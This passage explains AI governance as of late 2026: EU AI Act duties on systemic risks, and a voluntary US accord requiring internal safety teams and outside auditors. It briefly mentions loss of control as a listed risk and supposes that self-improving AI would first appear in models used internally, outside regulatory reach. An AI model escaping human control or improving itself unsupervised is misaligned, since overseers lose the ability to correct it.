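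By 2026 the companies were asking for government involvement, as the headline of Ewald's review indicates. The binding rules are mainly European. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. Under the Act, the Commission can fine these developers from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules due in August 2026 for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment.

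This is a kind of state supervision, but it applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. It largely doesn't cover a model that an American laboratory uses only internally, for instance to speed up its own research. If AI begins to improve itself, that will probably happen first in models used this way.

The American arrangement does cover what happens inside the companies, but it is voluntary. Technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according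 to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later.
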